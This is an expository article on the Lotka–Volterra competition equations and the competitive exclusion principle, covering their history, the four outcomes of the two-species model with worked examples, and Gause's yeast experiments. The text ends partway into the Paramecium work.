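# Lotka–Volterra competition equations and the competitive exclusion principle

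## Population limits, niches and the origin of the equations

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe how two populations change in size when each slows the growth of the other. Their inputs are how fast each population can grow, how large it becomes when it lives alone, and how much each individual of one population slows the growth of the other. These quantities determine whether one population will eliminate the other or both will persist. The competitive exclusion principle is the related verbal claim that complete competitors, populations that live on the same things in the same way, cannot coexist. Mathematicians and biologists developed the equations between 1926 and 1935 for organisms that share food or space, and later researchers have applied them to languages, technologies and firms.

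### Growth toward a limit

Write N for the population size, the number of individuals at a given time. If every individual adds the same amount to the population per unit of time, however crowded things are, then

dN/dt = rN.

Here dN/dt is the rate at which N changes, and r is the intrinsic growth rate, which is the growth rate per individual when the population is small and nothing limits it. It equals the birth rate minus the death rate per individual, so it can be negative. This growth is exponential. A population of 100 with r = 0.5 per year initially grows at a rate of 50 individuals a year, and reaches about 14,800 after ten years and about 2.2 million after twenty.

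No real population keeps this up. The simplest repair is to let growth per individual fall in a straight line as N rises, until it reaches zero at some size K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

This is logistic growth, and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which a population living alone stops growing. If the same population has a K of 1,000, then at 100 individuals the bracket equals 0.9 and the population adds 45 a year, not much less than before. It grows fastest at 500, when it adds 125 a year. At 900 it adds 45 again, and at 1,000 it stops growing. After ten years it has about 943 members, compared with 14,800 in the exponential population. The graph of its size over time is S-shaped.

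An equilibrium is a size at which dN/dt is zero, and the logistic equation has two of them, N = 0 and N = K. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small push. K passes: at 990 the population grows and at 1,010 it shrinks. Zero fails whenever r is positive, because ten individuals put on an empty island will multiply. (Much of the theory of competition asks the same question about an island that already holds a rival at its carrying capacity.)

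The logistic formula does not specify why growth slows. Lobry (2025), in *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*, a history of the mathematics behind the principle, derives it from two different mechanisms. In the first, microbes in a dish eat a fixed stock of food. They meet the food at a rate proportional to the product of the two quantities and turn a constant fraction of what they eat into more microbes, so the microbes present plus those the remaining food could still produce always add up to the same total. Substituting that total into the growth equation gives the logistic, with K equal to the mass of microbes that the original food can build. In the second, food is plentiful but the animals are aggressive, and each meeting between two of them slightly reduces the population. Meetings increase with N², so growth is rN − aN², where a measures the damage. This is the same equation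 with K = r/a, the level at which the population stops growing.

If a new disease raises the death rate, r falls. In the second account the equilibrium falls too, whereas it stays the same if K is a fixed property of the place. The evolutionary biologist James Mallet makes this point in *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form*. He also points out that when r is negative and N is above K, rN(1 − N/K) is positive, so the modelled population grows to infinity even though deaths exceed births. As far as Mallet can tell, ecologists only began to equate K with "carrying capacity" after the Second World War. The K form is practical for experimenters because they can measure K from a population that lives alone, but it is safer to interpret K as the size at which growth stops than as a quantity of food.

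### Competition and the niche

Growth slows near K because members of the same species compete with each other. Competition from another species slows it further, so the NIMBioS teaching text *Interspecific Competition* presents the two-species equations as the logistic equation with one more source of crowding. This crowding can take either of the forms in Lobry's two stories. In exploitative competition, one species harms another by using up a shared resource, while interference competition involves direct harm, such as fighting, poisoning or blocking access.

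How much two species compete should depend on how similar their needs are, which ecologists describe using the term niche. Joseph Grinnell, a Californian zoologist, used the term for the habitat and conditions that suit a species. Charles Elton, an English ecologist writing in the 1920s, used it for an animal's place in its community, above all what it eats and what eats it. In 1957, G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined the niche geometrically, as the region in which a species can persist within a space that has one axis for each condition and resource. A working definition that draws on all three is the resources and conditions a population needs, together with its effects on them.

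The equations have no term for the niche. Niche overlap can enter them only through a single number, the competition coefficient, and many later problems come from the difference between overlap and that coefficient.

### The logistic curve before competition

Pierre François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, published the logistic equation in 1838 to describe human populations. He began with exponential growth, which he took to be Malthus's law, and subtracted an unknown function of population size to represent the obstacles that growth creates to further growth. He then chose the square of the population because it was the simplest function. As Lobry recounts, he was open about this reason, and in 1846 he noted that one could make any number of other assumptions. He calculated a maximum population of 6.6 million for Belgium and 40 million for France, provided that Belgian laws and customs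 did not change much. Belgium now has more than eleven million inhabitants, but it is impossible to tell from the curve alone whether the condition failed or the maximum never existed.

Naturalists ignored Verhulst's work for most of a century. In 1920 Raymond Pearl, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleague Lowell Reed derived the same equation without knowing of it. They listed the properties that a growth curve in a limited area ought to have (flat at zero in the distant past, flat at a ceiling in the distant future, and one point where growth changes from speeding up to slowing down), found a formula with those properties, and then worked out the differential equation it satisfies. In 1927 Pearl acknowledged Verhulst's priority and adopted his name for the curve, "logistic". The same article included a close fit to yeast growth that did much to make the equation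 popular, more so than was reasonable in Lobry's view. In 1940 the probability theorist William Feller showed that an arctangent, which nobody proposes as a mechanism of growth, describes the growth of sunflowers at least as well as the logistic does. A close fit to an S-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism behind the equation, and the same caution applies to the equations for two species.

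### Predators and prey

Alfred Lotka came to populations from chemistry. He wanted to found a "physical biology" that would treat organisms and their raw materials as chemists treat reacting substances, and, as Kingsland (2015), in *Alfred J. Lotka and the origins of theoretical population ecology*, describes, he worked on it in isolation until Pearl noticed his articles in 1920. Pearl brought him to Johns Hopkins, where he wrote *Elements of Physical Biology* (1925). Vito Volterra was an eminent Italian mathematician, past sixty, when Umberto D'Ancona, a marine biologist and his future son-in-law, showed him records of the catch at three Adriatic ports. The share of predatory fish seemed to have risen during the First World War, when there was less fishing. (Later critics have disputed D'Ancona's statistics.)

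Both men, independently, wrote down the equations that most people mean by "Lotka–Volterra". *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*, a survey of how scientists build models, gives them as

dx/dt = ax − bxy,
dy/dt = −cy + dxy,

with x for the prey, y for the predators and positive constants a, b, c and d. The product xy comes from an analogy with colliding molecules: big fish bump into small fish at random, and with some probability eat them.

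The predator–prey equations differ from the competition equations. In the predator–prey equations, one population gains from encounters and the other loses, the prey alone grows exponentially with no carrying capacity K, and the two populations cycle endlessly. In the competition equations, each population is harmed by the other's presence, each levels off at its own K when alone, and endless cycles are impossible with only two populations.

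### Two species on one food

Volterra's memoir of 1926 treated competition as well. He imagined two species that eat the same food, and let the growth of each fall as the total eaten rises. *Resource competition and technological diversity*, which borrows the theory for the replacement of one technology by another, prints the equations in this form:

dN₁/dt = N₁[r₁ − γ₁(h₁N₁ + h₂N₂)],
dN₂/dt = N₂[r₂ − γ₂(h₁N₁ + h₂N₂)].

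Each individual of species 1 eats an amount h₁, and each individual of species 2 eats h₂, so the inner bracket is the total consumption and is the same in both equations. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly this consumption slows each species' growth.

Species 1 stops growing when total consumption reaches r₁/γ₁, and species 2 when it reaches r₂/γ₂. Suppose these levels are 100 and 80 kilograms a day. No single level of consumption then keeps both populations steady. At 90 kilograms, species 1 is still increasing while species 2 is declining, and consumption keeps rising toward 100, which makes species 2 decline faster.

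The proof starts by subtracting γ₁ times the growth per individual of species 2 from γ₂ times that of species 1. This cancels the food term and leaves the constant r₁γ₂ − r₂γ₁, which is positive in this example. N₁ raised to the power γ₂, divided by N₂ raised to the power γ₁, therefore grows exponentially for ever. Because food limits N₁, this can happen only if N₂ goes to zero. The starting numbers make no difference as long as some of species 1 are present. Volterra extended the result to any number of species on one food, and again a single species is left.

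He acknowledged that he had simplified by letting N take any positive value, not only whole numbers, by having births occur at every moment instead of in seasons, and by treating all members of a species as identical whatever their age or size. The exclusion results from a different assumption, that a single quantity, the total amount of food they eat, governs the growth of both species.

In 1925 Lotka said very little about competition, noting only that species competing for a common food supply form another large group of cases. He returned to the subject in a 1932 article and questioned why the same two constants, h₁ and h₂, should appear in both of Volterra's equations. Using the same constants amounts to assuming that the two species eat a single shared food, or a mixed diet in exactly the same proportions, which he thought narrow and unrealistic. Without this assumption, the equations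 can have four equilibria instead of Volterra's three, and both species may survive at the fourth. Lotka thought this was closer to nature, where species that share some of their food do live side by side, but he did not develop the point further.

### Gause, Witt and the name

The form now in textbooks comes from Georgy Gause, a Russian biologist then in his early twenties, who also tested it in the laboratory. Pearl helped him to publish in the United States, and in his foreword to Gause's *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) Pearl credited mathematicians such as Lotka and Volterra, among others, with more progress on population problems in fifteen years than in the whole earlier history of the subject. Gause started from the logistic equation and read the fraction (K − N)/K as the share of places still vacant. A second species fills some of those places. With the modern symbols,

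dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁,
dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁)/K₂.

The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1. Likewise, α₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2. If an individual of species 2 fills as many of species 1's places as two members of species 1 would, α₁₂ is 2.

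Volterra's equations are a special case of Gause's. In Gause's symbols, Volterra's α₁₂ is h₂/h₁ and his α₂₁ is h₁/h₂, so their product is always 1. If species 2 eats twice as much per head as species 1, for example, α₁₂ must be 2 and α₂₁ must be ½. Gause let the two coefficients vary independently, which makes Lotka's fourth equilibrium possible.

In 1935 Gause and the physicist Alexander Witt, a specialist in oscillations, added the graphical method that students still use to learn the model. They put N₁ on one axis and N₂ on the other, drew a line for each population where it neither grows nor shrinks, and determined the outcome from the relative positions of the two lines. Ribeiro (2025), in *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System*, considers this exposition clearer than anything in Volterra or Lotka. He prefers the name "Gause–Witt model" because of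 this exposition and Gause's experiments, and complains that many textbooks never cite the 1935 paper. Witt had little chance to claim credit, because Stalin's police arrested him in 1937 and he died in a Kolyma camp soon after. A monograph on oscillations that he had written with two colleagues was published in 1937 without his name. These events may have helped ecologists forget him, but that is speculation.

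The equations also have other names. Hutchinson called them the "Volterra–Gause equations", and *Resource competition and technological diversity* uses "Lotka–Volterra–Gause". Mallet reserves "Lotka–Volterra" for the version without K and calls the version with K "Gause–Witt".

Based on the historical record, Volterra has the best claim to the idea, and Gause wrote that Volterra was the first to treat competition theoretically. Lotka's part was smaller, but his objection led to the analysis of coexistence. Ribeiro's case is strong for the graphical method but weaker for the equations, which Gause built on the work of the other two. As LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* notes, textbooks usually print "Lotka–Volterra competition model", and that usage is unlikely to change. Without the word "competition", "the Lotka–Volterra equations" usually means the predator–prey equations.

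## The two-species equations and their four outcomes

Lotka's fourth equilibrium, with both populations present, depends on four numbers: the two carrying capacities and the two competition coefficients. Gause's equations are easier to read for this purpose with all the crowding gathered into one fraction:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁),
dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂).

The bracketed factor scales down the exponential growth r₁N₁. The sum N₁ + α₁₂N₂ measures the crowding on population 1 in equivalents of its own members. Population 1 stops growing when this sum reaches K₁, regardless of how much each species contributes to it.

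Suppose K₁ = 1,000, K₂ = 800, α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 0.6, and each population has 400 individuals. Population 1 experiences crowding of 400 + 200 = 600 and grows at 40% of its maximum rate per head. Population 2 experiences crowding of 400 + 240 = 640 against its lower carrying capacity of 800, and grows at 20% of its maximum rate per head. Both populations are still increasing, but their final sizes can't be determined from that alone.

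### Growth when rare

The shortest route to the outcome is to ask what happens to each population when it has almost disappeared. Suppose population 1 lives alone at its carrying capacity and a handful of individuals of population 2 arrive. They are too few to crowd each other or to disturb population 1, so N₂ is practically zero and N₁ stays at K₁. Each newcomer then contributes growth at the rate

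r₂(1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂).

When species 1 is at its carrying capacity, a small population of species 2 can grow only if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. Likewise, when species 2 is at its carrying capacity, species 1 can recover from low numbers only if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. In both cases, the abundant species must cause less crowding than it would take to stop the rare one from growing.

In the example, 1,000 members of population 1 count as 600 members of population 2. That is below population 2's carrying capacity of 800, so population 2 grows when rare, at a quarter of r₂. Similarly, 800 members of population 2 count as 400 members of population 1. That is below population 1's carrying capacity of 1,000, so population 1 grows when rare, at 60% of r₁.

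A species' invasion growth rate is its per-capita growth rate when it is rare and its competitor is at equilibrium. In *Signs of stabilisation and stable coexistence*, a review of how plant ecologists test for coexistence, Broekman, Muller-Landau and colleagues (2019) show that species in the two-species model coexist stably if and only if both invasion growth rates are positive. The same rule applies to Volterra's model of two species sharing one food. With his coefficients, only the species that can keep growing at the higher level of total consumption has a positive invasion growth rate, so the two rates are never both positive.

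### Two tests, four combinations

Each population either grows when rare or does not, which gives four combinations. The carrying capacities in the table are 1,000 and 800 throughout.

| α₁₂ | α₂₁ | α₁₂K₂ (must be below 1,000) | α₂₁K₁ (must be below 800) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 400 | 600 | Stable coexistence at about 857 and 286 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 400 | 900 | Population 1 excludes population 2 |
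| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1,200 | 600 | Population 2 excludes population 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1,200 | 900 | Founder control |

Population 2 wins in the third row despite its smaller carrying capacity because each of its members limits population 1's growth as much as one and a half members of population 1 would.

The tests cover only what happens close to zero, but Gause and Witt's graph shows why they also determine what happens everywhere else. With N₁ on the horizontal axis and N₂ on the vertical, population 1's zero-growth line, where it neither grows nor shrinks, is N₁ + α₁₂N₂ = K₁. This line meets the horizontal axis at K₁ and the vertical axis at K₁/α₁₂, which, as NIMBioS explains, is the number of individuals of population 2 that would fill population 1's capacity by themselves. Population 1 grows below its line and shrinks above it. Population 2's zero-growth line runs from K₂ on the vertical axis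 to K₂/α₂₁ on the horizontal.

For the first row, population 1's line runs from 1,000 on the horizontal axis to 2,000 on the vertical, and population 2's from 800 on the vertical to 1,333 on the horizontal. They cross, and at the crossing neither population changes. Solving the two line equations together gives its position:

N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁),
N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁).

Each numerator is positive when that population can grow when rare. Here the numerators are 600 and 200, and the denominator is 0.7, so the populations settle at about 857 and 286. A course exercise, *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model*, lists this point and the three other equilibria: both populations at zero, and either one alone at its carrying capacity. In the wedge between the lines near the horizontal axis, population 1 shrinks and population 2 grows, and in the wedge near the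 vertical axis the reverse happens. Both movements lead to the point where the lines cross, so the populations reach it from any starting numbers above zero.

Raising α₂₁ to 0.9 moves the far end of population 2's line in from 1,333 to 889, so the whole line now lies below population 1's. Between the two lines, population 1 grows and population 2 shrinks. A pair of populations on the upper edge of this strip moves straight down into it, and a pair on the lower edge moves straight to the right into it. No pair that enters can leave, and the only place it can settle is at 1,000 of population 1 and none of population 2. The formula for the crossing gives minus 182 for N₂, so the lines do not meet at any possible population sizes. The third row is the mirror image, with population 2's line on the outside.

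The lines also cross in the fourth row, at about 571 and 286, but the wedges now lead away from the crossing, toward one axis or the other. *Direct competition and mutualism*, a chapter of an online ecology textbook, compares the shape to a saddle. A ball that rolls exactly along the crest comes to rest in the middle, and any other ball ends up on one side. The starting numbers determine which population survives, an outcome called founder control.

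A criterion by the ecologist John Vandermeer, reported by LibreTexts, distinguishes the two kinds of crossing. He linked coexistence to crop mixtures that need less land than the same crops in separate fields. At the stable crossing, population 1 stands at 86% of the size it reaches alone and population 2 at 36%. If they were crops, it would take 1.21 hectares of separate fields to match one hectare of the mixture. At the founder-control crossing, it would take 0.93 hectares. The rule holds for straight zero-growth lines but can fail for curved ones. The requirement that both species grow from low numbers still works in LibreTexts's curved examples.

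### Which competition must be stronger?

Ecologists often summarise the condition for coexistence by saying that competition within species must exceed competition between species. Whether this is true depends on how the two are compared, and the coefficients α₁₂ and α₂₁ make it easy to choose the wrong comparison.

It helps to write the model with absolute coefficients, which measure the fraction of r that one individual removes:

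dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂),

and likewise for population 2. Nothing has changed except the bookkeeping. The within-species coefficients a₁₁ and a₂₂ are 1/K₁ and 1/K₂, and the between-species coefficients a₁₂ and a₂₁ are α₁₂/K₁ and α₂₁/K₂. Dividing the test α₂₁K₁ < K₂ by K₁K₂ turns it into a₂₁ < a₁₁. The other test becomes a₁₂ < a₂₂. Each species must therefore do more harm to itself than it does to the other. This is the exact sense in which competition within must exceed competition between, and Broekman and colleagues insist on it because the short version is so easy to misread.

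The misreading compares how much growth a species loses to one of its own members with how much it loses to one of its rival's. For population 2, this only tests whether α₂₁ is below 1. In the second row of the table, both coefficients are below 1, at 0.5 and 0.9, yet population 2 still dies out. In terms of the absolute coefficients, each member of population 1 lowers its own population's growth by 0.1% of r₁ and population 2's growth by 0.1125% of r₂. Population 1 can therefore sustain numbers at which population 2 declines.

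With the same two coefficients but equal carrying capacities of 1,000, the populations would coexist at about 909 and 182. They can also coexist when a member of population 2 crowds population 1 more than one of population 1's own members does. With the original capacities, α₂₁ = 0.6 and α₁₂ = 1.1, they settle at about 353 and 588. A population can invade if the coefficient for its rival's effect on it is below the ratio of its own carrying capacity to its rival's. In teaching slides from the University of Northern British Columbia (UNBC), a population with a K of 100 can invade a rival with a K of 50 if this coefficient is below 2, but can invade a rival with a K of 200 only if it is below 0.5.

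LibreTexts goes further and calls the textbook slogan incorrect even when it compares the effects of one species on itself and on the other. Its coefficients are in raw units of growth, not divided by r, and in those units the objection is right. If r₁ is 0.1 and r₂ is 0.5, each member of population 1 in the coexistence example reduces its own population's per-capita growth rate by 0.0001 per year and population 2's by 0.000375. The effect on population 2 is nearly four times as large, yet both populations persist because r₂ is five times r₁. The numerical example in LibreTexts compares −1 with −1.153, but by the book's subscripts the second number is the effect of species 2 on species 1, so the example refutes a slightly different slogan. The slogan is correct if every effect is measured as a share of the affected species' r.

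Multiplying the two conditions gives a weaker one, α₁₂α₂₁ < 1. Broekman and colleagues call this stabilisation and interpret it as the sign of a niche difference, meaning that different things limit the two species. Coexistence requires stabilisation, but stabilisation does not guarantee it. In the second row, the product is 0.45 and population 2 still dies out. Founder control requires a product above 1, while exclusion can happen at any value.

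Stabilisation has to overcome the difference in fitness between the competitors. The review measures this difference by a "fitness ratio", the square root of a₂₂a₂₁/(a₁₁a₁₂), which is above 1 when population 1 suffers less from competition overall. It measures niche overlap by the square root of α₁₂α₂₁. The species coexist when the fitness ratio lies between the overlap and its inverse. In the coexistence example the ratio is 1.37, between 0.55 and 1.83. Raising α₂₁ to 0.9 increases the overlap, which lowers the upper bound to 1.49, and also raises the ratio to 1.68, so population 2 is excluded. Population 2 could avoid exclusion by differing more from its rival or by becoming a more equal competitor.

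### Speed and the time to exclusion

Neither test contains r₁ or r₂. Each r multiplies a whole equation, so it changes how fast a population grows or shrinks without shifting either zero-growth line. Lecture slides from West Virginia University list r and the starting numbers as irrelevant to the outcome in every case except founder control. In that case, two small populations may both grow at first, and the faster one can become large enough to exclude the other.

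The size of r makes a great difference to how long everything takes. Suppose r₂ is 0.1 a year and α₂₁ is 0.9. When population 2 is rare it changes by

0.1 × (1 − 900/800) = −0.0125,

or a loss of 1.25% a year, and halves in about 55 years. Its extinction is certain in the model and would be almost invisible to a biologist with a three-year grant. With r₂ = 1, as for an insect or a small weed, each halving would take five and a half years.

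The decline is faster while population 2 is still common. If both populations start at the old equilibrium of 857 and 286, α₂₁ rises to 0.9, and population 1 adjusts quickly as population 2 shrinks, the first halving of population 2 takes about 26 years. Later halvings approach 55 years each, and population 2 reaches its last individual after roughly 377 years. Stabilisation slows the decline but is too weak to prevent extinction. As population 2 shrinks, its members crowd each other less, and the extra members of population 1 that replace them do not quite cancel this relief. If α₁₂α₂₁ were exactly 1, they would cancel it, and the percentage loss would stay the same throughout the decline.

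Two species may live side by side for decades while one is slowly excluding the other. Peter Chesson's review *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) discusses models based on this possibility, called "unstable coexistence", in which diversity decays slowly. He argues that such models should also include stabilising mechanisms, since these can be present but too weak for full stability. Researchers cannot distinguish slow loss from a true equilibrium just by finding both species in a census, but they can by making one species rare and observing for long enough whether it recovers.

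Recovery is slow for the same reason. *Direct competition and mutualism* calculates its speed by approximating the equations as linear near the equilibrium and finding the rates at which small displacements shrink. In the coexistence example with both r's at 0.1, the slowest of these rates is about 2% a year, so the effects of a bad winter could last for decades.

The claim that r does not affect the winner assumes that K stays fixed when r changes, which, as Mallet points out, need not be so. Suppose a new disease adds 0.03 a year to population 2's death rate and leaves the crowding effects unchanged. Then r₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.07, and K₂ falls with it from 800 to 560. Population 1 still crowds population 2 as much as 600 of population 2's own members would, so population 2, which could coexist before, now dies out. *Coexistence and Exclusion of Stochastic Competitive Lotka-Volterra Models*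 (2016) writes the model with raw rates of growth and competition, and in that form the growth rates do enter the conditions for coexistence. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but applying them requires knowing whether whatever changed r also changed K, which cannot be determined from the equations.

### When the two lines coincide

There are borderline cases between the four outcomes. In one, the two sides of both tests are equal, which requires α₁₂ = 1.25 and α₂₁ = 0.8 when the capacities are 1,000 and 800. The two zero-growth lines then coincide, so the formula for their crossing gives zero divided by zero. Every point on the shared line is an equilibrium, including 1,000 and 0, 500 and 400, and 0 and 800.

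The final population sizes depend on the initial ones. If the two species have equal r's, they keep their initial proportions. If a disturbance kills some of both, they regrow in the new proportions. Both persist, but this is not stable coexistence, because neither recovers a lost share. *Direct competition and mutualism* describes the saddle as flattened into a taco shell, with a level bottom along which a ball can stop anywhere. In a finite population, chance births and deaths would keep shifting the proportions until one species died out.

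Coincident lines need two exact equalities, which no real pair of species is likely to satisfy. They matter for the competitive exclusion principle because they are the one exception to Volterra's result. His species on a shared food always have α₁₂α₂₁ = 1, which rules out both coexistence and founder control. One species therefore excludes the other unless both stop growing at exactly the same level of consumption. *The interplay of selection and dormancy in a Moran model can lead to coexistence of types* (2026) similarly notes that in the Lotka–Volterra model, when competition is symmetric between two types of individual, a type that can invade takes over completely. Stable coexistence and founder control appear only when competition within types differs from competition between them.

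### What the equations assume

The four outcomes follow from the equations with certainty, but the equations describe very simple populations. K₁, K₂ and both coefficients are constants in the equations, while real values drift as food, climate and habits change. Pearl's use of the logistic curve shows the risk of assuming constant values. Mallet recounts that Pearl fitted the curve to the population of the United States and predicted that it would level off at 197 million, a figure the country passed long ago.

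The model also treats the effects of competition as linear and immediate. In the University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1*, the harm to each species is proportional to the number of its competitors, so the thousandth competitor does as much harm as the first. There is no delay while food runs down or young animals grow up. Mallet adds that graphs of population growth against density are often skewed in nature, whereas the logistic equation predicts a symmetrical hump. He still defends the competition model as a first approximation, which works best when populations grow little in each generation and are already near equilibrium.

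In the logistic equation, per capita growth declines linearly with population size, so it is highest when the population is smallest. Real animals, however, may need others nearby to find mates or defend themselves against predators, so a very small population can shrink even without a competitor. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. A species with a strong Allee effect can fail the test for growth when rare and yet persist once it is numerous, so failing the test no longer proves that coexistence is impossible.

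The equations also assume that populations are well mixed, so every individual competes equally with every other, and unstructured, with no sexes, ages or stages. *Effects of stage structure on coexistence* (2021) relaxes this last assumption by letting competition act separately on adult fertility and juvenile survival. Each process has its own coefficients, and the outcome for the whole life cycle can differ from the one that a single set would predict. An ecologist who measures competition only among seedlings may therefore mispredict the outcome of competition between tree species.

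In the two-species equations, the environment is constant. *Coexistence and Exclusion of Stochastic Competitive Lotka-Volterra Models* is part of a line of work that adds random disturbance to the equations, with some models also letting the environment switch abruptly between states. The question is then whether a rare population grows on average over good and bad years.

Finally, the model assumes that neither population evolves. The UNBC slides list no genetic structure and no migration among the assumptions it inherits from the logistic equation. Ruling out evolution is hardest to justify when exclusion is slow. A decline of 377 years gives a short-lived species hundreds of generations in which to change its diet or habits, and it only needs to lower α₂₁ from 0.9 to just under 0.8 to survive.

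## Gause's experiments with yeast and Paramecium

Gause published the equations with a plan for testing them on living organisms. Anyone can choose values of α₁₂ and α₂₁ that fit the curves to a set of counts, so he also tried to derive the coefficients from whatever was slowing growth and compare them with the fitted values. He began with two yeasts, in the autumns of 1931 and 1932, and then turned to *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond animal that eats bacteria.

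### Two yeasts and their alcohol

One species was brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The other came from a Moscow museum collection, mislabelled as *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*. Gause later learned that it was some other small budding yeast, which he never identified. It is called the kephir yeast here.

Gause boiled dried beer yeast in water, filtered the liquid, added 5% sugar and put ten cubic centimetres into each container. The liquid stood 8 centimetres deep in a test tube, where little oxygen reached the cells, and less than a centimetre deep in a small flask, where more did. He added one species or both to each container. At each chosen hour he took three containers, counted the cells, and spun the yeast down to measure its volume. Volume mattered more to him than numbers because a cell of brewer's yeast is about three and a half times as large as a cell of the other species.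 He used 111 containers in 1931 and 168 in 1932.

Alcohol stopped the yeasts' growth by killing new buds as they separated from the mother cell. Plenty of sugar remained when growth stopped, and young cells added to a finished culture could still multiply a little. Earlier, Richards had found that adding 1.2% alcohol cut the final yield to 65% of normal, while Klem had seen no effect below 3%. Gause's results in his own medium agreed with Richards's. Even 1% lowered the yield considerably, and his cultures stopped growing at around 2%. Each yeast therefore competed by producing alcohol, which harmed itself as well as its rival. Volterra's argument about a shared food still applies, with alcohol in place of food, provided that alcohol is the only thing limiting both.

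Gause estimated K and r from the yeasts grown alone. For each species he plotted the logarithm of (K − N)/N against time, which gives a straight line if growth is logistic, and took r from the slope. In the 1931 test tubes brewer's yeast had a K of 13.0 units of volume and an r of 0.218 per hour, against 5.8 and 0.061 for the kephir yeast. Then he went to the mixed cultures, read off both volumes at several moments, measured the slope of each growth curve with a tangent meter, and solved the equations for the only unknowns left. With brewer's yeast as population 1,

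α₁₂ = [K₁ − N₁ − K₁(dN₁/dt)/(r₁N₁)]/N₂,

and likewise for α₂₁. The answers fluctuated from moment to moment. Three values for α₂₁ in 1931 were 0.501, 0.349 and 0.467, and he used their average, 0.439. For α₁₂ he used 3.15.

Gause then checked the coefficients against alcohol production. In the 1931 tubes, a unit of kephir yeast produced 2.19 times as much alcohol as a unit of brewer's yeast, so α₁₂ should have been 2.19 if alcohol alone caused the harm. The growth curves had given 3.15, and Gause supposed that other waste products were adding to the harm. For the 1932 flasks, alcohol production predicted coefficients of 1.25 and 0.80, and the growth curves gave 1.25 and 0.85. This is the best quantitative evidence in the book, because the alcohol measurements were independent of the mixed cultures. The match to the second decimal must be partly luck, since Gause's appendix tables show that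 the alcohol figure for the kephir yeast is an average of six measurements ranging from 0.18 to 0.31.

### Which yeast should have won?

Gause did not apply the growth-when-rare test to these constants. Brewer's yeast can grow when rare if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁, and the kephir yeast can if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂.

| Series | K₁ | K₂ | α₁₂ | α₂₁ | α₁₂K₂ | α₂₁K₁ | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
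| Test tubes, 1931 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 3.15 | 0.439 | 18.3 | 5.71 | Kephir yeast |
| Test tubes, 1932 | 6.25 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 0.400 | 9.15 | 2.50 | Kephir yeast |
| Flasks, 1932 | 9.80 | 6.9 | 1.25 | 0.850 | 8.63 | 8.33 | Brewer's yeast |

Based on the constants, brewer's yeast has the competitive advantage when there is more oxygen. The other species has it when there is little oxygen, even though it grew more slowly and reached less than half the volume of brewer's yeast.

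I would not rely on the first row, because the kephir yeast passes its test only narrowly, with 5.71 against 5.8. Two of the three measured values of α₂₁ would have made it fail, which would mean founder control. If the coefficients are calculated from alcohol production instead, the species that tolerates more alcohol should win. Gause found that growth stopped at 1.47% alcohol for brewer's yeast and 1.43% for the kephir yeast in 1931, at 1.53% for both in the tubes of 1932, and at 2.03% and 1.78% in the flasks. These figures predict a narrow win for brewer's yeast, a tie, and a clear win for brewer's yeast, respectively. The two methods give the same prediction only for the flasks.

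Gause's yeast experiments could not test whether one species would eventually exclude the other, because he never renewed the liquid. In the model, exclusion happens when individuals die or leave and one species fills more of the vacated places than the other. In the tubes, alcohol built up and stopped growth, so neither species could replace the other and their proportions stayed roughly fixed. Those proportions depend heavily on the growth rate r, which has no effect on which species wins in the long run. Brewer's yeast took most of the volume because it grew 3.6 times as fast, and it would have done so even if it were certain to lose later.

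In Gause's worked example for 1931, the calculation reaches 9.06 units of brewer's yeast and 1.25 of kephir yeast by 40 hours. Brewer's yeast then stops growing, because its crowding, 9.06 + 3.15 × 1.25, almost exactly equals its capacity of 13.0. Crowding for the kephir yeast is only 5.2 against a capacity of 5.8, so under the equations it keeps growing and brewer's yeast declines. Gause tells the reader to treat any such decline as zero, since growth in these cultures "simply ceased". This was reasonable for the tubes, but it removes the part of the model that produces exclusion.

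Renewing the liquid might not have quickly shown which yeast would win in the 1931 case. A few cells of kephir yeast in a full culture of brewer's yeast would have doubled in number about once a month, but the mixed cultures ran for little more than two days. A quick result was more likely in the flasks, where the kephir yeast, once rare, should have halved in number every 18 hours.

A later refit of Gause's 1931 data shows how easily they can be overinterpreted. San Diego State University's *Math 122* (2001), a calculus course for biologists, fits the competition equations to his measurements and extends the simulation to 500 hours, when brewer's yeast has almost disappeared. The course attributes this to an inherent advantage of the slower kephir yeast. But the fitted equations have an equilibrium with both species present, at 10.37 and 0.85 units, which implies competition coefficients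 of about 2.80 and 0.485. These values produce founder control, in which the winner depends on the starting amounts, and the kephir yeast wins in the simulation because of those amounts. The course also states that Gause changed the liquid every three hours, but Richards did that, with brewer's yeast alone, and the yeast grew exponentially.

### *Paramecium* on a daily ration

Gause needed a culture that kept going long enough to show whether one species would finally displace the other, but his first attempts with protozoa did not provide one. He put five *Paramecium caudatum* and five *Stylonychia mytilus*, another single-celled animal, into oat broth that he did not renew. He calculated that each *Stylonychia* took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while *Paramecium* had very little effect on *Stylonychia*. In a thicker broth with wild bacteria, the effects were reversed. He called this the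 "alchemical stage" of the research and began controlling the food.

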